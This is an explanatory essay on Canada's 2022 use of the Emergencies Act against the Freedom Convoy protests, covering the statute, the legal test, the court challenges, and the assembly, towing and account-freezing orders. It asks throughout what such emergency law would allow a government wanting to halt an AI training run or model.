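# Canada's 2022 use of the Emergencies Act and what it implies for halting AI

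## What is Canada's Emergencies Act, and what happened in February 2022?

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the federal cabinet take special temporary measures in a national emergency, such as banning certain gatherings or taking control of public utilities. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's cabinet invoked it for the first time in February 2022, against the "Freedom Convoy", a protest by truckers and their supporters against COVID-19 rules. Protesters had filled the centre of Ottawa with vehicles, and others had blocked several US border crossings. A public inquiry later concluded that the government had met the Act's test for invoking it. Two courts have ruled that it had not, and the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the government's appeal.

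A government that decides it must stop an AI system within hours or days may find that no AI law gives it the power, leaving only general emergency law. Canada used such a law, the Emergencies Act, in response to street protests in 2022, and an inquiry and the courts later reviewed that use. The Act does not mention AI, so what it would allow must be inferred from its wording and from how officials and judges have interpreted it since.

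Halting AI can mean several things. A government might stop a training run, the computation, often weeks or months long, in which a developer builds a model from data. It might make a company withdraw a model that people already use. Or it might leave the developer alone and cut off the computers, electricity, network connection or payments on which the training or the model depends. The choice determines who receives the order. A training run has a location and an operator whom officials can name, but a model in use may run in many data centres at once, some of them abroad, and the people able to cut it off may work for cloud companies, utilities or banks that had no part in building it. The 2022 case is instructive here because the government gave orders to banks and tow-truck operators as well as to protesters.

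### From the War Measures Act to the Emergencies Act

For most of the twentieth century, Canada's main emergency law was the War Measures Act, which Parliament passed in August 1914 and based partly on Britain's Defence of the Realm Act. Niemczak and Rosen (2001), in *Emergencies Act*, a background paper for members of Parliament, count three periods of use. The first ran from 4 August 1914 to 10 January 1920, and the second from 25 August 1939 to 1945. The third began in October 1970, when the government used the law against the Front de libération du Québec, a violent separatist group. The powers tended to outlast the emergencies that prompted them. After the Second World War, Parliament passed laws that kept some wartime orders in force until 30 April 1951, and in December 1970 it replaced the October measures with a temporary act that continued many of them for another five months.

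The War Measures Act left almost everything to cabinet. Once ministers had a proclamation issued that war, invasion or insurrection existed, "real or apprehended", section 2 made the proclamation "conclusive evidence" of the fact, so someone who believed there was no insurrection had no case to make in court. Cabinet could then make whatever orders it thought necessary for the security, defence, peace, order and welfare of Canada. In 1923 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, dealt with this power and treated the existence of an emergency as a question of "statesmanship" that judges were reluctant to take up. The Federal Court of Appeal recalled that ruling in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the latest judgment on the 2022 declaration.

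Parliament softened the War Measures Act slightly in 1960 by requiring that a proclamation come before both Houses, which could consider ending it. But the same amendment shielded anything done under the Act from the new Canadian Bill of Rights. Chalupovitsch (2022), in *Law Library of Congress Report Examines the Canadian Emergencies Act*, recounts criticism that the law violated due process and freedom of speech. Niemczak and Rosen add complaints that it gave the government too much power and Parliament very little control, allowed no review by judges, and had a poor scheme for compensating people who suffered loss.

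The Emergencies Act, which received royal assent on 21 July 1988, repealed the War Measures Act and addressed these complaints more or less one by one. Cabinet must now believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists. The first version of the bill required only that cabinet be "of the opinion" that one did, and the Federal Court later took the change as a sign that Parliament expected judges to review cabinet's decision. The preamble makes emergency measures subject to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This part of the constitution, in force since 1982, lets courts strike down laws and government acts that limit basic rights without justification. Section 4 bars orders that alter the Act itself or intern citizens or permanent residents on grounds such as race, ethnic origin or religion. Section 48 requires a minister to award reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers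 loss from an emergency measure. In the public summary of its January 2026 judgment, *2026 FCA 6*, the Federal Court of Appeal attributed the Act's narrow definitions to Parliament's wish to avoid the abuses of the older law.

### The four kinds of emergency

The Act, in the Government of Canada's version current to 26 May 2026, provides for four kinds of emergency. Cabinet can declare any of them only if the situation is also a "national emergency" under section 3, which requires, among other things, that no other law of Canada can deal with it effectively.

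| Kind | What must cause it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Public welfare emergency (section 5) | A natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days |
| Public order emergency (section 16) | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days |
| International emergency (section 27) | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving Canada and at least one other country | 60 days |
| War emergency (section 37) | War or other armed conflict, real or imminent, involving Canada or an ally | 120 days |

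The 2022 declaration was of a public order emergency, the kind with the shortest life.

### From proclamation to inquiry

The power to declare an emergency formally belongs to the Governor in Council, meaning the Governor General (the King's representative in Canada) acting on the advice of cabinet, but in practice cabinet decides and the Governor General signs. In court, the government's lawyers argued that the Governor in Council was the sole decision-maker and legally distinct from cabinet, so evidence about what ministers knew was irrelevant. The Federal Court of Appeal called the idea of a separate decision by the Governor in Council a fiction, since the Governor in Council never held a separate meeting. In 2022, cabinet had delegated the decision to the Prime Minister.

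Before declaring a public order emergency, cabinet must consult the government of each province where the effects occur (section 25). If the effects are confined to one province, cabinet may not proceed unless that province has indicated that the emergency exceeds its own capacity or authority, which gives the province something close to a veto. If the effects reach several provinces, and consulting one of them first would unduly jeopardise the plan, cabinet may consult that province afterwards, but before the matter goes to Parliament. The duty is looser for international and war emergencies, where cabinet must consult only as far as it thinks "appropriate and practicable" (sections 35 and 44).

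Cabinet then issues a proclamation. Under section 17, it must concisely describe the emergency, the special measures cabinet expects to need and, if the effects do not extend to the whole country, the area they cover. It takes effect the day it is issued, without prior approval from a judge or Parliament. This is probably the statute's most attractive feature for anyone considering how to halt an AI system that must stop the same day.

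A proclamation imposes no obligations until Cabinet makes orders or regulations under it. These may cover only the subjects that the Act lists for that type of emergency (there is no such list for a war emergency), and Cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that each one is necessary. Section 61 gives Cabinet two sitting days, meaning days when the House concerned meets, to lay each order before Parliament. Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can then force a debate on revoking or amending an order, but both Houses must agree to the change. Orders that the government keeps out of the official gazette go instead to a parliamentary committee, which considers them in private and can revoke them on its own.

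Parliament votes on the declaration after it is in force. Within seven sitting days, a minister must lay a motion for confirmation before each House, along with the government's reasons and a report on the provincial consultations (section 58). If Parliament is not sitting, it must be summoned to sit within seven days, or at the earliest opportunity if an election is under way. Debate starts on the next sitting day and continues without interruption, and if either House votes no, the declaration ends that day. Section 58 doesn't limit the length of the debate, so a declaration can run for some time before either House votes on it.

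A public order declaration expires after thirty days unless cabinet continues it. Cabinet can do this as often as the facts justify, for up to thirty days at a time, but each continuation requires a new review of the orders and another confirmation vote. Cabinet can also revoke the declaration at any time, and either House of Parliament can revoke it by majority vote. Under section 59, ten senators or twenty members of the Commons can force their House to take up a revocation motion within three sitting days, with debate limited to ten hours. All orders made under the declaration end when it expires or is revoked.

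The remaining checks are at least partly retrospective. A committee of both Houses must review how the government uses its powers. It must report at least every sixty days while the declaration is in force, and again within seven sitting days of the declaration's expiry or its revocation by cabinet (section 62). The committee includes at least one member from every party with twelve or more seats in the Commons, and its members swear an oath of secrecy. Within sixty days of the end of the emergency, cabinet must also set up an inquiry into the circumstances of the declaration and the measures taken, so the government appoints the inquiry into its own conduct. The inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end of the emergency (section 63).

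The Emergencies Act has no section on judicial review, but challengers can apply to the Federal Court for it, as they can with other federal decisions. The Federal Court of Appeal found it "very clear" from the Act's legislative history that Parliament intended this. Review is slow, however. Four sets of applicants filed challenges between 17 and 23 February 2022. One applicant, a nurse named Kristen Nagle, also asked for a stay, which would have suspended the measures in the interim, but the court heard her motion on 25 February, two days after the government had revoked them. The Federal Court ruled on the merits in January 2024. By then the dispute had no practical effect, but the judge heard it anyway, partly because leaving the Act's limits uncertain would have a "social cost" the next time a government invoked it. If the government stopped an AI developer's training run under a thirty-day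 declaration, the developer could likewise expect a ruling on legality, and perhaps compensation, long after the run was due to finish.

### The protests and the declaration

On 19 November 2021, the Public Health Agency of Canada announced that from 15 January 2022 truck drivers would no longer be exempt from the requirement to be fully vaccinated to enter Canada. A convoy protesting the rule left Prince Rupert, on the Pacific coast, on 22 January and gathered supporters as it drove east. It reached Ottawa on 28 January with thousands of people and hundreds of vehicles, many of them large transport trucks, and brought traffic around Parliament to a standstill. Many participants were peaceful, but residents lived with constant horns, fireworks and exhaust fumes, and there were reports of harassment and assault.

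Within days the protesters were putting up structures and saying they would stay until governments withdrew every COVID-19 mandate. Ottawa's police chief said on 2 February that "there may not be a policing solution". The mayor declared a local state of emergency on 6 February, and the next day an Ontario court granted a ten-day injunction against the protesters' horns.

Meanwhile the protest had spread to the border. A blockade at Coutts, Alberta, started on 29 January. A week later the province asked for federal equipment and personnel to help move about 70 large vehicles and 75 smaller ones, because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that polices much of rural Canada, had run out of local and regional options. On 6 February protesters closed in on the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor, Ontario, and Detroit. The bridge carried around $390 million in trade a day,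 26 per cent of the country's exports by road and 33 per cent of its imports, according to Transport Canada's *Backgrounder on the Road Blockade At The Ambassador Bridge*. Further blockades followed at two other Ontario bridges, at Emerson in Manitoba and at South Surrey in British Columbia.

Ontario declared a province-wide emergency on 11 February, and a court granted an injunction against the Ambassador Bridge blockade the same day. Police cleared the bridge on 13 February. Traffic at the other two Ontario crossings was moving again by 14 February, the day of the federal proclamation. This timing makes the proclamation harder to justify, because the Act can be used only when other laws cannot deal with the emergency.

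The Prime Minister convened a crisis group of ministers and senior officials on 10, 12 and 13 February, and the full cabinet met on the 13th. On 14 February the RCMP arrested eleven people at Coutts and seized 14 firearms, body armour and a large supply of ammunition. Prosecutors charged four of them with conspiracy to commit murder. About 500 trucks and other vehicles were still in downtown Ottawa. That day, four days after the crisis group first met, the Governor General proclaimed a public order emergency on the Prime Minister's recommendation.

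The government issued two legal instruments on 15 February, one restricting assemblies and the other directed at the protesters' money. Access was restored at Coutts the same day and at Emerson the next day. On 16 February the government put a motion to confirm the declaration before Parliament. Between 17 and 21 February, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people, removed 115 vehicles and dismantled the blockades. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, when police had almost finished clearing the protest, and the motion went to the Senate the next day. The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, nine days after making it and before the Senate had voted.

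The later stages roughly followed the statute. Parliament set up its review committee on 3 March 2022. Cabinet ordered the inquiry on Monday 25 April, the day after the 60-day deadline, which fell on a Sunday. The commissioner, Ontario judge Paul Rouleau, released the Public Order Emergency Commission's five-volume *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) on 17 February 2023, three days before it was due. The litigation has taken far longer. The Supreme Court of Canada granted the government leave to appeal in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) on 22 October 2026, more than four and a half years after the last truck left Ottawa, and gave it until 23 November to file its notice of appeal.

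## How did the government decide that the legal test was met?

The legal test for a public order emergency is spread over two statutes. Section 17 of the Emergencies Act allows a declaration only if the Governor in Council "believes, on reasonable grounds", that such an emergency exists and that dealing with it requires special temporary measures. Section 16 defines a public order emergency as one that arises from "threats to the security of Canada" and is serious enough to be a national emergency. Section 3 defines a national emergency, and section 16 takes its definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. If any part of the test is not met, the declaration is unlawful.

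Belief on reasonable grounds requires more than suspicion but less than proof. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Reasons for Judgment* (2026) summarise the Federal Court's ruling, which set the threshold at the point where "credibly-based probability replaces suspicion" and looked for an objective basis in compelling and credible information. Cabinet did not have to believe that an emergency was more likely than not, the standard civil courts use for disputed facts.

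Section 2 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024), or CSIS Act, counts four kinds of activity as threats to the security of Canada:

- (a) espionage or sabotage that is against Canada or harms its interests, and activities that support either;
- (b) foreign-influenced activities in or relating to Canada that harm its interests and are secret, deceptive or threatening to anyone;
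- (c) activities in or relating to Canada that promote or support serious violence, or the threat of it, against people or property, for a political, religious or ideological objective here or abroad;
- (d) activities that aim to undermine the constitutional system of government by covert unlawful acts, or ultimately to destroy or overthrow it by violence.

Lawful advocacy, protest and dissent do not count unless people carry them on together with one of the four.

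The definition classifies conduct by its kind and often by its purpose. Apart from the word "serious" in (c), it depends little on the size of the harm, so it can cover a plot involving a few rifles but not a blockade that costs the country billions. Parliament wrote it in 1984 to define what CSIS may investigate. Perrin Beatty, the minister who sponsored the Emergencies Act, told the House of Commons in 1987 that the government had deliberately borrowed the definition because Parliament had examined it thoroughly only a few years before.

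A national emergency under section 3 must be urgent, critical and temporary, and must fit one of two branches. Under the first, the situation seriously endangers the lives, health or safety of Canadians, and its scale or nature exceeds a province's capacity or authority to deal with it. Under the second, it seriously threatens the federal government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. Under either branch, the situation must also be one that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada". Parliament added the definition and this last-resort clause while the bill was in committee, to satisfy critics who thought the original had too few safeguards. Nobody in the litigation claimed that the protests met the second branch, so the government's case depended on the first.

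### The advice that reached the Prime Minister

The Incident Response Group, a crisis group, met three times before the declaration. Its members had information that extremists were taking part in the protests, including members of a group called Diagolon. Police had found firearms, prohibited magazines and body armour at the home of Diagolon's founder and arrested him in January, before he came to Ottawa. At the third meeting, the Incident Response Group also considered using the armed forces. Government lawyers later argued that soldiers lacked the necessary towing equipment and crowd-control training. That may be right, but redactions in the minutes hide the discussion, and ministers did not mention the option in the reasons they gave Parliament.

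Cabinet left the decision to the Prime Minister, who consulted the premiers on the morning of 14 February. The Minister of Public Safety's *Report to the Houses of Parliament* (2022) records these consultations. The Federal Court of Appeal read it as showing that only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland and Labrador supported using the Act, for a limited time. Most provinces replied that they could cope and that a declaration would be divisive and unnecessary. In the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act Letter to Premiers* (2022), sent the day after the proclamation, the Prime Minister called the protesters' activity "a threat to our democracy". The Federal Court later pointed out that he did not directly address whether the situation exceeded a province's capacity or authority.

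The last advice Prime Minister Justin Trudeau received before deciding was a memorandum from Janice Charette, then acting Clerk of the Privy Council, the head of the federal public service. She recommended invoking the Act. The government has released the memorandum only in heavily redacted form. The legible background section covers disruption, damage to the economy and a general sense of unrest. The Federal Court of Appeal found no discussion of a specific risk of serious violence anywhere in the document.

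Charette reported no current evidence that extremist groups or international sponsors were significantly involved. She argued that unrest across the country and beyond it might give the movement further momentum and do irreparable harm to social cohesion, national unity and Canada's international reputation. Her department believed this fitted the statutory definition of threats to the security of Canada, "though this conclusion may be vulnerable to challenge". The conclusion was indeed vulnerable, because none of those three harms is among the four activities listed in the CSIS Act, and Charette's finding on extremists and foreign sponsors weakened the two most obvious routes to meeting the definition, (b) and (c).

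In her memorandum, Charette also told the Prime Minister that a more detailed threat assessment was on its way to him "under separate cover". She later testified that no such written assessment existed. On 14 February she had asked for an alternative to CSIS's assessment, but nobody completed one before the proclamation that day, so the Prime Minister made the decision without the promised document.

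### Five grounds for the declaration

Cabinet listed five grounds in the Government of Canada's *Proclamation Declaring a Public Order Emergency* (2022). Three are economic: the blockades' damage to the economy, the harm to relations with the United States and other trading partners, and the breakdown in supplies of essential goods. The other two concern violence. The first on the list is the blockades, together with threats to resist their removal by force, and the last is the "potential" for more unrest and violence.

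Only the first ground follows the CSIS Act. The government copied almost all the wording of activity (c) and added "including critical infrastructure" after the reference to property. It claimed that protesters were carrying on the blockades "in conjunction with" activities directed toward serious violence, not that blocking a road is violent in itself. Protest also loses its exemption under the CSIS Act when it is carried on in conjunction with such activities.

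All parties to the litigation accepted that (c) was the only relevant activity, although some of the facts had a connection with (b) and (d). The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation analysed hacked data from a crowdfunding site and found that 55.7 per cent of 92,844 donations had come from the United States. Foreign influence falls under (b) only if it is secret, deceptive or threatening, and a donation from abroad is not necessarily any of these. A convoy group called Canada Unity had also proposed that the Senate and the Governor General join it in a committee that would order an end to the vaccine mandates. The proposal made no constitutional sense, but the group had circulated it widely, so it was hardly the covert or violent subversion that (d) describes.

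Two days after the proclamation, the government set out its reasons in the Department of Justice Canada's *February 14, 2022 Declaration of Public Order Emergency* (2022), usually called the Section 58 Explanation after the section that requires it. Courts treat it as the official reasons for the decision. But it mentions the resignation of Ottawa's police chief on 15 February, so officials must have finished it after the decision was made.

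The economic case is the most detailed part. Officials cited daily trade of $390 million at the Ambassador Bridge, $73 million at Emerson and $48 million at Coutts. They also counted twelve other protests that had disrupted border crossings in the week before the declaration. They acknowledged that the bridge had already reopened. Of the crossings still blocked, the government gave figures only for Emerson and Coutts, which together accounted for $121 million a day. That was still a large loss, but less than a quarter of the loss when all three were closed.

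The evidence of shortages was weaker. Officials wrote that failing to keep the crossings open "could result in a shortage of crucial medicine, food and fuel", but they did not identify a shortage that had already happened. Protesters at Emerson appear to have let medical supplies and livestock through.

The evidence of danger to health was somewhat better in Ottawa. People, some of them outside Canada, had flooded the city's 911 line with calls. Officials also wrote that the occupation was delaying emergency medical responders and had caused many medical appointments to be cancelled. The Federal Court of Appeal later found nothing in the Section 58 Explanation to suggest that anyone's health and safety were seriously at stake. That finding is hard to reconcile with these passages, although officials gave no figures or examples to support them.

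Economic harm could help show that the situation was grave, but it could meet the CSIS Act's definition of a security threat only if blocking infrastructure counted as serious violence against property, and both courts rejected that reading. The declaration therefore depended heavily on evidence of actual or threatened violence.

### Coutts and the other evidence of violence

The strongest evidence was the 14 firearms that the RCMP seized at Coutts on 14 February, the day after ministers' last meeting. The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the appeal, describes the murder conspiracy alleged against four of the people arrested there as a plot to kill RCMP officers. The Minister of Public Safety and the Clerk both testified that the discovery of the firearms had sharply raised concern.

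An armed plot against police by people with a political aim would clearly fall under activity (c). It is less clear what Coutts proved about protests elsewhere. In the Department of Justice Canada document, officials inferred from the weapons that there were "elements within this movement that intend to engage in violence". Some of the seized equipment bore Diagolon insignia, and Diagolon's founder had gone to the Ottawa protest, which gives the inference some support. But one armed group at one crossing is a narrow basis for a declaration covering the whole country, and the police had dealt with that group under the ordinary criminal law before the proclamation. Coutts was much better evidence of a threat to the security of Canada than of a national emergency that no other law could deal with.

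The most serious allegation behind the declaration, a conspiracy to murder police officers, was never proven in court. Two of the four men charged pleaded guilty to lesser firearms offences in early 2024. In August 2024 a jury acquitted the other two of the conspiracy but convicted them of mischief and weapons offences. These outcomes do not show that the Prime Minister was wrong to take the arrests seriously. Prosecutors must prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than reasonable grounds to believe, and a court reviewing the declaration must judge it on the information the decision-maker had at the time.

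Elsewhere, most of the evidence concerned threats. People associated with the Quebec City protest had threatened to take up arms and attack the provincial legislature, but the protest passed without violence. Someone had urged people to bring "arms" to a demonstration at the border between Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. An Ottawa tow-truck operator reported death threats from protest supporters who wrongly believed he had helped the police. Officials also cited two bomb threats against Vancouver hospitals and suspicious packages sent to members of Parliament in Nova Scotia, but conceded that they had not linked either to the convoy. Several of these would be serious if true, but officials named few sources and gave few details. The Federal Court of Appeal saw "very little hard evidence" of serious violence or threats of it outside Coutts.

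### What CSIS concluded

CSIS had applied the same definition to the protests and reached the opposite conclusion. Its director, David Vigneault, told the inquiry that the agency had "at no point" assessed the protests in Ottawa or elsewhere as a threat to the security of Canada under section 2 of the CSIS Act. He had felt obliged to make that position clear, and cabinet had access to the agency's threat assessment when it considered the matter.

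Vigneault nevertheless came to support invoking the Emergencies Act. His two positions are consistent if the borrowed words mean something broader when cabinet applies them, or if cabinet could apply the same meaning to more information than CSIS had. A person might also support the decision because emergency powers were useful, but that would not make them lawful. His support therefore helps the government's legal case only if one of the first two explanations holds.

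Not every agency had been as sceptical as CSIS. On 7 February, an intelligence bureau of the Ontario Provincial Police called the convoy a "threat to national security". This supports the government's case to some extent, though the statute does not use that phrase or give the bureau the role it gives CSIS.

Both sides in the litigation agreed that CSIS's opinion did not bind cabinet. The Federal Court of Appeal thought the opinion still deserved substantial weight, because investigating such threats is one of the agency's main jobs. Ministers who were dissatisfied with it could have asked CSIS, the RCMP or another department for more analysis. The Clerk did ask for more on the last day, which suggests that at least one senior official saw the need for it.

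### Had other laws run out?

Some of the government's arguments under the last-resort clause were based on real gaps in the law. Ontario's emergency statute allowed the province to authorise people to help but expressly did not let it compel them, and tow-truck operators had refused to move the trucks. A province could suspend insurance only for vehicles registered there, and the convoy's vehicles came from across the country. Officials also argued that only a federal order could reach every financial firm, because money could move between federally and provincially regulated ones.

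For Ottawa, however, officials wrote that the city's police could not enforce the law because of "the overwhelming volume of protesters". The problem they described was a shortage of officers, and it is not obvious how new offences would help a force that could not enforce the existing ones. Officials also noted that protesters had ignored court injunctions and Ontario's emergency rules, which carried fines of up to $100,000 and up to a year in prison. Ontario had made those rules only on 12 February, two days before the declaration, so there had been little time to see whether they would work.

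Commissioner Brenda Lucki, the head of the RCMP, wrote in an e-mail exchange on 13 and 14 February with the chief of staff to the Minister of Public Safety that "we have not yet exhausted all available tools" under existing legislation. She pointed out that police could lay charges under the Criminal Code for offences then taking place, and that Ontario's emergency powers would provide further deterrents.

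It is less clear who in cabinet knew this. The Federal Court of Appeal writes at one point that Lucki "advised Cabinet", but her e-mail went to a minister's office, and she testified that she had been unable to present her view or the policing plan to the Incident Response Group on 13 February. The ministers at that meeting may never have heard the opinion that most directly contradicted the case for a declaration, rather than having heard and dismissed it.

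### The government's reply

In response to the CSIS assessment, the government argues that cabinet may read the definition more broadly than an intelligence agency does. CSIS uses it to decide what to investigate, while cabinet uses it to decide whether the country needs temporary powers over assemblies, property and essential services. On this view, holding ministers to CSIS's reading would in effect give the agency the power to declare an emergency.

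The argument is persuasive about who decides but weaker about what the phrase means. Section 16 gives the phrase "the meaning assigned by" the CSIS Act, which leaves little room for a second meaning, and the Federal Court of Appeal complained that the government never explained precisely how the change of context altered it. The judges added that if the meaning did vary, it should be stricter for cabinet, whose emergency powers intrude much further on people's liberties than CSIS's powers. A more modest argument would be that ministers applied CSIS's definition to a wider range of facts. Neither court objected to that in principle, but the government would have to produce those facts.

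The government also argues that ministers had to act quickly on incomplete information. In a submission to the Supreme Court, the Attorney General of Canada contends that the lower courts judged the decision with hindsight and gave "threat" and "serious violence" an unreasonably rigid meaning. The government had also told the appeal court that cabinet did not have to wait for more assessments or for violence to break out. This argument has considerable merit, because activity (c) covers threats of violence as well as acts, and a law that made ministers wait for the first death would be a poor emergency law. When the Public Order Emergency Commission released Commissioner Rouleau's report, it announced that he had found the "very high threshold" for using the Act had been met.

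Urgency can explain why nobody finished the threat assessment, since the Clerk requested it only on the day of the declaration. It does much less to explain two other gaps in the record, because in both cases someone in the federal government already had the information. Ministers did not hear the RCMP commissioner's opinion when they met on 13 February, and the reasons given to Parliament on the 16th did not respond to the provinces that had objected two days earlier.

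## What did the emergency orders require of protesters, tow-truck operators and banks?

Cabinet divided the emergency measures of 15 February 2022 between two instruments. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Measures Regulations* (2022), or the Regulations, covered protesters, places and tow trucks. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), or the Economic Order, covered money. Neither named any individual protester, and both remained in force until 23 February.

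### Assemblies, protected places and tow trucks

The main prohibition barred people from joining a public gathering that could reasonably be expected to cause a "breach of the peace" by seriously disrupting trade or the movement of people or goods, interfering with critical infrastructure, or supporting serious violence or the threat of it. Cabinet took this test from section 19 of the Emergencies Act, which lists what orders may cover in a public order emergency.

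The ban covered the whole country. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures*, a clause-by-clause guide to both instruments, police could disperse an assembly before any breach of the peace occurred, and a participant could commit the offence at any stage "from preparation to execution".

Other rules kept people away from these assemblies. Nobody could travel to one or move around within its area, except people who lived there, worked there or had other business there. Leaving the area remained legal. Foreign nationals could not enter Canada to join in. Adults could not bring anyone under 18 within 500 metres, which addressed a difficulty for the police. The Federal Court of Appeal notes that between 8 and 10 February, almost a quarter of the roughly 418 convoy vehicles in Ottawa had children present. Section 5 prohibited giving property to anyone to help them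 take part, or to benefit a participant.

Section 6 listed protected places that the authorities could secure, including Parliament Hill, government buildings, war memorials and any other place the Minister of Public Safety chose to add. The list also covered "critical infrastructure", which included power stations, transmission lines, telecommunications infrastructure, hospitals, railways, ports and border crossings, but it did not mention data centres.

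Section 7 of the Regulations let officials compel towing, which Ontario's emergency law did not. The minister, the head of the RCMP or anyone acting for them could require any person to help remove, tow or store a vehicle or other object that was part of a blockade. "Any person" includes the owner of a crane or a storage yard as well as a towing firm. They could make the request orally if they confirmed it in writing as soon as possible, and the person had to comply immediately. The federal government had to pay the local market price for the service, and anyone who suffered loss, injury or damage could apply for compensation under the Act.

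Breaking any of these rules was an offence, punishable by up to a $500 fine and six months in prison on summary conviction (the procedure for minor cases), or up to a $5,000 fine and five years in prison on indictment. Prosecutors could still charge people after the revocation for offences committed while the Regulations were in force.

### Why the courts found the assembly ban too broad

Both courts that reviewed the Regulations found that they unjustifiably limited freedom of expression, which section 2(b) of the Charter protects. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the government's argument that a blockade is physical coercion and expresses nothing. The Supreme Court had once given illegal parking as an example of conduct that can count as expression if the driver means to convey something by it, and the protesters plainly did. The protection excludes violence and threats of violence,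 but not noise and disruption.

The bigger problem was that the orders also covered people who blocked nothing. A person holding a placard on Parliament Hill risked up to five years in prison because others at the same protest had parked trucks across the street. Anyone who walked over to join them or brought them food and water risked the same penalty.

Hardly anyone in the litigation disputed that clearing the blockades was an important aim, so the government's justification depended on whether the Regulations restricted expression more than was reasonably necessary. The judges identified two narrower options. Cabinet could have confined the ban to Ontario and Alberta, where the protests had been most active, and extended it later if necessary. It could also have banned people from creating a blockade, but not from attending a protest that might involve one.

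Two provinces had already taken the second approach, and the person with the placard would not have broken either province's rules. On 28 January, the day the convoy reached Ottawa, Nova Scotia banned interrupting the normal flow of traffic on its highways. It set fines of $3,000 to $10,000 for individuals and $20,000 to $100,000 for corporations, with no criminal penalties. Ontario's emergency rules prohibited impeding access to critical infrastructure and highways. Police there could order a person to move, or to remove a truck, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the person was breaking the rules, and could remove the truck themselves if the person refused.

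The government's best answer was that officers had to remove everyone, including people holding placards, to shrink the protest site and clear it safely, and that peaceful protesters could go elsewhere. This is plausible for the few blocks around Parliament. But section 6 already allowed the authorities to secure Parliament Hill and any other place the minister designated. That power might have met the need without making attendance at a protest a crime across the country.

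Cabinet had borrowed its wording from the Emergencies Act, but that did not help either, because an order can keep to the subjects that the Act permits and still violate the Charter. The Federal Court relied on the borrowed wording when it rejected a separate claim about freedom of peaceful assembly. The Federal Court of Appeal did not decide that claim, but it made clear that it was not endorsing the lower court's reasoning.

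### Who was a designated person?

The Economic Order targeted "designated persons", which it defined as any individual or entity "engaged, directly or indirectly" in an activity that sections 2 to 5 of the Regulations prohibited. The term is misleading because nobody designated them. People became designated persons by what they did, such as blocking a street in Ottawa with a truck, and stopped being designated persons when they stopped doing it. Under ordinary financial sanctions, a government usually publishes a list of names and banks check their customers against it. In February 2022 the government published no such list, and a person could lose access to an account without a hearing, a charge or a conviction.

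The definition also covered donors, because section 5 of the Regulations prohibited giving property to benefit participants. It did not cover anyone who donated only before 15 February, since neither instrument was retroactive. The RCMP chose not to pursue any donors. In the *Affidavit of Denis Beaudoin* (2022), the force's director of financial crime explained that passing on their names "would have had no immediate impact to end the protest peacefully".

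Some Conservative members of Parliament said they had heard from constituents whose accounts were frozen after they made small donations. CTV News' *RCMP says it did not provide names of convoy donors* calls these claims unverified. They are possible, because information about donations through the GiveSendGo crowdfunding site was public and a bank could have acted on it without prompting from the police.

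### What financial firms had to do

Section 3 of the Economic Order listed the firms covered, including banks, credit unions, insurers, trust and loan companies, securities dealers, money transfer businesses, virtual-currency exchanges, crowdfunding platforms and payment processors. Many of these are provincially regulated, so the list went well beyond the institutions Ottawa normally supervises.

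As soon as the Order came into force, every firm on the list had to stop dealing in designated persons' property, "wherever situated", and handling transactions connected with it. Firms also had to stop making money or virtual currency available to designated persons and providing them with financial services. The money in a "frozen" account stayed there, but the customer could not spend or withdraw it.

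A firm could do this only if it knew which of its customers were designated persons, so section 3 also required it to check "on a continuing basis". The Department of Justice's guide explained that the checks should let a firm identify new designated persons and resume business with customers who had left the protest.

Section 5 of the Order also required firms to tell the head of the RCMP or of CSIS "without delay" about any property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, and about any transaction involving that property. Section 6 allowed federal, provincial and territorial institutions, including police forces, to give firms information if the institutions were satisfied that this would help apply the Order.

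Crowdfunding platforms and payment processors that held a designated person's property also had to register with the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), the agency that collects reports on suspected money laundering, and report suspicious transactions and those of $10,000 or more. A witness told the parliamentary review committee that this lowered the risk of platforms receiving illicit funds and gave investigators more information. The requirement can't have achieved much in eight days, since FINTRAC had only begun a pre-registration process when the government revoked the Order.

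Section 7 protected firms from civil suits, and from proceedings under the Emergencies Act, for complying with the Order. A bank risked prosecution if it missed a designated person, but faced little legal risk from a customer whose account it froze while trying to comply. Banks therefore had an incentive to freeze accounts in doubtful cases.

Canadian courts could already freeze accounts, as an official acknowledged before a parliamentary committee in a transcript on openparliament.ca. The official said the Order had allowed the RCMP to share information with financial firms and the firms to act on it. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), a set of briefing notes, adds that existing federal financial laws did not require institutions to review their customers and stop dealing with people involved in illegal activity. The Order mainly made freezes faster, because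 no judge had to approve each one.

### From a police list to a frozen account and back

The Economic Order did not explain how banks should find out which of their customers were at a protest, so Beaudoin devised a procedure. Provincial and Ottawa police gave the RCMP the names of suspects in their criminal investigations, and the RCMP sent a first batch of 15 to financial firms. Provincial police also recorded the licence plates of vehicles blocking downtown Ottawa. The RCMP then checked police records and public sources for corroboration. Its disclosure form has spaces for the registered owner, results from several database searches, social media accounts, any company involved and camera observations.

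The RCMP tried to contact many of the people concerned before disclosing their names, but did not contact suspects in the criminal investigations. Officers warned those who refused to leave that they could lose access to their bank accounts. They withheld the names of people who wanted to leave but could not get their trucks out.

On 16 February, Edward Cornell, who later challenged the measures in court, and another protester, Vincent Gircys, took part in a press conference at which, according to Beaudoin, they urged people to come to Ottawa. The RCMP disclosed their names, among others, because of what it considered the two men's "overt participation in prohibited activities".

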